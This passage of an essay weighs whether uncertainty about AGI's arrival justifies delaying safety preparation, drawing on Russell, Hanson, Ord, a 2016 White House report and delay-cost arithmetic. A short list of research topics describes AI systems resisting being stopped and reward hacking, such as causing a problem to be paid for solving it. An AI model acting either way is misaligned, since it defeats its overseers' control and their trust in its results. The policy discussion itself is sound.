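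Scoring a whole set of forecasts is fairer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does this for a survey that people filled in before the results were known. Todd also marks both his successes and his failures, though his misses share a cause, so they are closer to one miss than to several. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. It did, which made his forecasts too cautious for both mathematics and programming.

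None of this shows whether a forecaster reasoned well. Rutherford was wrong, but he reasoned from evidence. He knew that bombarding atoms took far more energy than it released, and he could not have known about a mechanism that nobody had yet thought of. A listener in 1955 who concluded that fusion power must be far off because no one can know when it will come would have been right without any evidence.

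The forum post will have the same problem in 2032. If AGI has not arrived by then, that will be hardly any evidence for the writer's forecast over one that gave AGI a 30% chance, even though the writer will seem to have won the argument. AGI's absence would be only about 1.4 times as likely on the writer's forecast as on the 30% forecast. Its arrival would be 300 times as likely on the 30% forecast as on the writer's.

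## From "far off" to "not worth preparing for"

The forum writer who put the chance of AGI arriving by 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000 drew no conclusion about whether to prepare for it. The critic complained that almost every reader would take the post to mean that work on AGI's dangers was not urgent. The writer replied that urgency was a separate question, and that someone could argue for starting the work now even if AGI were 50 or 100 years away.

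The writer was right on this point. To decide when to start preparing, people also need to know how long preparation takes, how much harm it could prevent, what it costs, and whether early work helps.

### Russell's asteroid

In reply to Ng's remark about Mars, Stuart Russell wrote in 2019 that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he expected that a worldwide emergency project would start straight away rather than waiting until 2068, because no one could say in advance how much time the work would need.

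The asteroid is an easier case than AGI. The astronomers know the date, they are sure of the collision, and everyone agrees it would be a disaster. People dispute all three points about AGI. The example shows that a problem fifty years away can deserve work today, but not that AGI is such a problem.

Russell also thought the comparison with Mars was false. Worrying about overcrowding there sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already spend heavily on making AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This comparison is fairer, but if the launch were three centuries away, the planners could still leave the air supply to their descendants, provided they knew how long it would take to build.

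### Asking for a schedule

In 2017 Yudkowsky took up another of Russell's examples, in which astronomers spot an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. If someone said there was nothing to do until it got closer, Yudkowsky would ask her for a schedule of what people should do and how many years before the landing they should start each task. If she had none, he would conclude that she was procrastinating. He also thought that anyone who really couldn't find a way to prepare should be alarmed, and should at least ask whether somebody else had an idea.

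Preparation is harder to schedule for AGI than for the spaceship, because "Start ten years before it arrives" is useless advice if no one can know the date. The critic in the forum discussion made the same objection to the rule that preparation should begin when the time left equals the time needed, arguing that nobody will know either number until it is too late.

A workable schedule would have to name something observable, such as AI doing a tenth of all office jobs, and its proposer would have to explain why that would happen early enough to leave time to prepare. The critic guessed that any sign impressive enough to worry a sceptic would come no more than about two years before AGI.

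### What a delay costs

Suppose preparation takes *L* years. If it starts now, it will finish in time as long as AGI takes more than *L* years to arrive. If it starts after a delay of *d* years, AGI has to take more than *L* + *d*. The delay therefore forfeits the cases in which AGI arrives between *L* and *L* + *d* years from now. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives within *t* years, the lost chance of being ready is:

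*F*(*L* + *d*) − *F*(*L*)

The forecaster whose median wait was 30 years, with a log standard deviation of 1.0, gives AGI a 13.6% chance of arriving within ten years and a 34.3% chance within twenty. If preparation takes ten years and she starts now, she has an 86.4% chance of being ready when AGI arrives. Waiting ten years to start lowers that chance by about 21 percentage points, to 65.7%.

She may have thought she had twenty years to spare, because AGI was thirty years away and the work takes only ten. That would be true if she were sure of the date.

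The table shows how many percentage points she loses with other forecasts, for the same ten-year delay and ten-year lead time.

| Median wait | Log standard deviation 0.3 | Log standard deviation 1.0 | Log standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 9 | 21 | 16 |
| 100 years | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 years | 0 | 0.3 | 2 |

Being less sure of the date usually means she has more to lose by waiting, because it puts more probability on the next twenty years. The right-hand end of the top row is an exception. AGI there has a 23% chance of arriving within ten years, before she could be ready even if she started today, so she has less to lose by waiting.

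The bottom row supports what Ng said in 2015. If his hundreds or thousands of years meant a median of 300, a ten-year delay lost almost nothing, and he could reasonably leave the problem to later researchers. With a median of 40 years, in line with his 2023 figures, and a log standard deviation of 1.0, the same delay loses 16 points.

The chance of being ready in time matters only if being ready is worth something. Suppose AGI would do £10 billion less damage to a country that had prepared for it. A delay that lowers the chance of being ready in time by 21 percentage points then costs £2.1 billion on average, or £210 million if the preparation has only a one in ten chance of working. Suppose also that waiting would save £500 million, because preparing too early is wasteful. The country should then start now if the preparation is sure to work, but wait if the chance is one in ten. Two officials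 who agree about when AGI will arrive could therefore disagree about whether to start now, because they disagree about how likely the preparation is to work.

### "I don't know how to work on it"

Ng's remark that he did not know how to work on the problem is a claim about tractability, meaning whether effort would make any progress. That claim could be true or false however far off the problem is. Engineers could start work today on deflecting an asteroid due in 2069, whereas nobody can stop an earthquake due tomorrow.

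If early work cannot help, delaying it does no harm, however soon AGI arrives. But Ng's claim would be frightening if AGI were two years away. It sounds reassuring only because he paired it with a distant date, on the assumption that researchers will learn how to work on the problem before they need to.

Within a year and a half of his remark, other researchers were listing things to work on. The White House had asked the public for advice on AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collected some of the replies. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford named four "shovel ready" research topics:

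- *Scalable oversight* means getting an AI system to behave as if people were watching it closely when they can rarely check its work.
- *Interruptibility* means making sure that a system has no incentive to resist when people try to stop it.
- Research on *reward hacking* tries to prevent a system from earning its reward by a destructive shortcut, such as causing a problem so that it can be paid for solving it.
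- *Value learning* means working out what people want from imperfect evidence, since they are not fully rational and may give no direct feedback.

The institute could cite at least one recent paper on each topic, and Google's research company X endorsed a similar list. So by 2016 it was no longer true that nobody knew how to start.

It is harder to say whether the work was productive. Reward hacking became a familiar fault of later AI systems, so researchers had found a real problem, but finding it early did not solve it. They also had some luck, because the topics suited systems that learn from data, which is how developers still build AI. A researcher in 1985 might have spent years on the safety of expert systems, programs that followed rules written by hand, and very little of that work would apply today.

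People can also give up on a problem too quickly. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that many of those who think the United States and China could never verify an agreement on AI have spent less than eight hours on the question. During the Cold War, he said, the two sides wanted to prove to each other that they were scrapping bombers. Eventually someone thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. He thinks people have ideas like that only after working on a problem for a long time. If he is right, the lead time has to include the years spent finding out what to do.

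### The best case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has made the most careful argument for putting the work off. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he agrees that AI will eventually deserve a lot of effort, but thinks it is too early. People will know more later, and they will have more to spend if they save their resources. He imagines people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. They could not have done anything useful, because they had no idea what a bomb or a website would be.

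Hanson added in a 2022 blog post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, that people have usually learned to control a system by studying in detail how it works. He also worries that if experts warn the public too early, people will have stopped listening by the time the danger is real.

His point about money is stronger than it may look. In the example with a median of 30 years, waiting a decade cuts the chance of being ready from 86.4% to 65.7%, a drop of about a quarter. If she invests the money during that decade at 2.8% a year above inflation, it grows by about a third, which makes up for the loss. This assumes that a third more money does a third more good and that she actually invests it, whereas a government that only postpones the work gets no such benefit.

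But Hanson concedes that we had better do something if AGI could arrive suddenly in any year, even with an average wait of two centuries. Its chance of arriving next year would then be 1 in 200, which he calls "pretty high". He rejects this picture because he expects AI to progress in many small steps, as railway locomotives did. If so, the total time is much more predictable, and might be 10% more or less than expected.

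Hanson's argument for waiting therefore depends on knowing roughly when AGI will arrive. Anyone who says that no one can know the date can't use his argument to justify waiting, and by his reasoning has a reason to start preparing.

Hanson's forecast now looks weaker than his reasoning. In 2019 he thought AGI was at least a century away, and said he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience in AI who thought it was close. By 2025 Demis Hassabis and others were predicting it within five years. Progress since 2019 may well have come in small steps, as Hanson expected, but those steps have come quickly.

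### Ord's answer

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord accepted much of the case for waiting. He compared our view of the distant future to short-sightedness. He argued that specific research done now on a distant danger might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because the early work could easily address the wrong problem, or later tools could make the research much easier.

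He thought other kinds of work were more valuable if people did them early. Training people, raising money and working out which problems matter most are useful whatever form the danger takes, and he guessed that some of this work could be ten times as valuable early on. Some research also has to happen in order, because each step depends on the one before. So someone who agrees with Hanson about specific research could still have plenty to do now.

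Twelve years later Ord was more worried about people waiting too long. His Forethought essay describes two mistakes he considers all too common among policy-makers. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date they like, as the mayor beside the volcano does. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord thinks this is very unlikely to happen until transformative AI arrives, when governments will have time only for rushed and clumsy measures. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) also lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among its common errors.

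Ord's own forecasts are some evidence that waiting does not settle when AI will arrive. In 2014 he relied on a survey in which experts gave a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. In July 2026 his median for transformative AI was 2038, and he told Wiblin that he could not rule out it arriving within nine months. Human-level and transformative AI are different events, but the range of possible dates had narrowed little in twelve years. Hanson could fairly answer that people learned a great deal in those years about what kind of AI they would have to control, which may matter more than the date.

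Ord also warns that people who are sure AI is near may make the opposite mistake and abandon everything that takes more than a year or two. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He recommends that governments do more to prepare for an early arrival and start on institutions and treaties that will take many years.

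### The White House in 2016

In October 2016, a committee of the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". A few paragraphs later, it concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

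The committee gave a reason other than distance for its conclusion, although those two sentences, side by side, look like the step from "far off" to "not worth preparing for". It thought that in the near to medium term the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It wanted officials to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks that AI already posed, fund research on longer-term capabilities, and watch for signs that general AI was approaching. MIRI, which takes the danger very seriously, called the result very promising.

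The committee's reason is good if it is true, because nobody has to choose between two forecasts that call for the same action. Whether the forecasts call for the same action depends on how long preparation takes. Researchers had told the government that major advances in computer science took 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If methods for controlling AGI took as long, an official who thought AGI might arrive in 20 years had at most five years to spare. That official would have wanted a large research programme on control almost at once, while one who expected AGI in a century would not.

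The forecast itself is harder to defend. It rested partly on evidence about AI, namely that decades of work on narrow systems had made little headway towards general ones. But the covering letter went further and called it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans' broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. The report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

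If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% probability by 2040 implies 44% by 2036. For the probability to be only 10% by 2036 but still 50% by 2040, the yearly chance would have to jump from about 0.5% to 14% in 2036. The committee was free to disagree with the survey, whose predictions it called highly uncertain. But in a footnote it cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips, and it did not apply this warning to its own 20-year forecast. That forecast may still come true, since 2036 is ten years away.

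Others came closer to arguing that preparation can wait. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, reported that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni opened the White House's conferences on AI that year by saying there was ample time to address concerns about AGI in the future. President Obama told *Wired* that if general AI was three or five decades away, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it coming and figure it out, though he thought it prudent to decide in advance what the signs would be.

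Some of those signs have since appeared. Researchers had told the government to look for a single method that could do work that once took several, and for systems that could apply what they had learned to new tasks. One example was a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models can now do all of this, but experts still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

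### British ministers in 2026

British ministers have recently argued the opposite, that the possibility of a disaster is a reason to prepare. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, reported in September that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wanted Britain to take a lead in addressing the technology's threats. According to Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs around the start of December that he had been warned AI could advance beyond human control. A few days later, Narayan suggested that he was worried about the possibility of extinction.

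A minister can say all this without predicting that AGI is near. In PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), Narayan asked for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". He can want defences and dislike gloomy forecasts without contradicting himself.

But to show that a particular defence is worth building now, ministers would still have to estimate how likely the danger is, how long the defence would take to build, and how much it would help.
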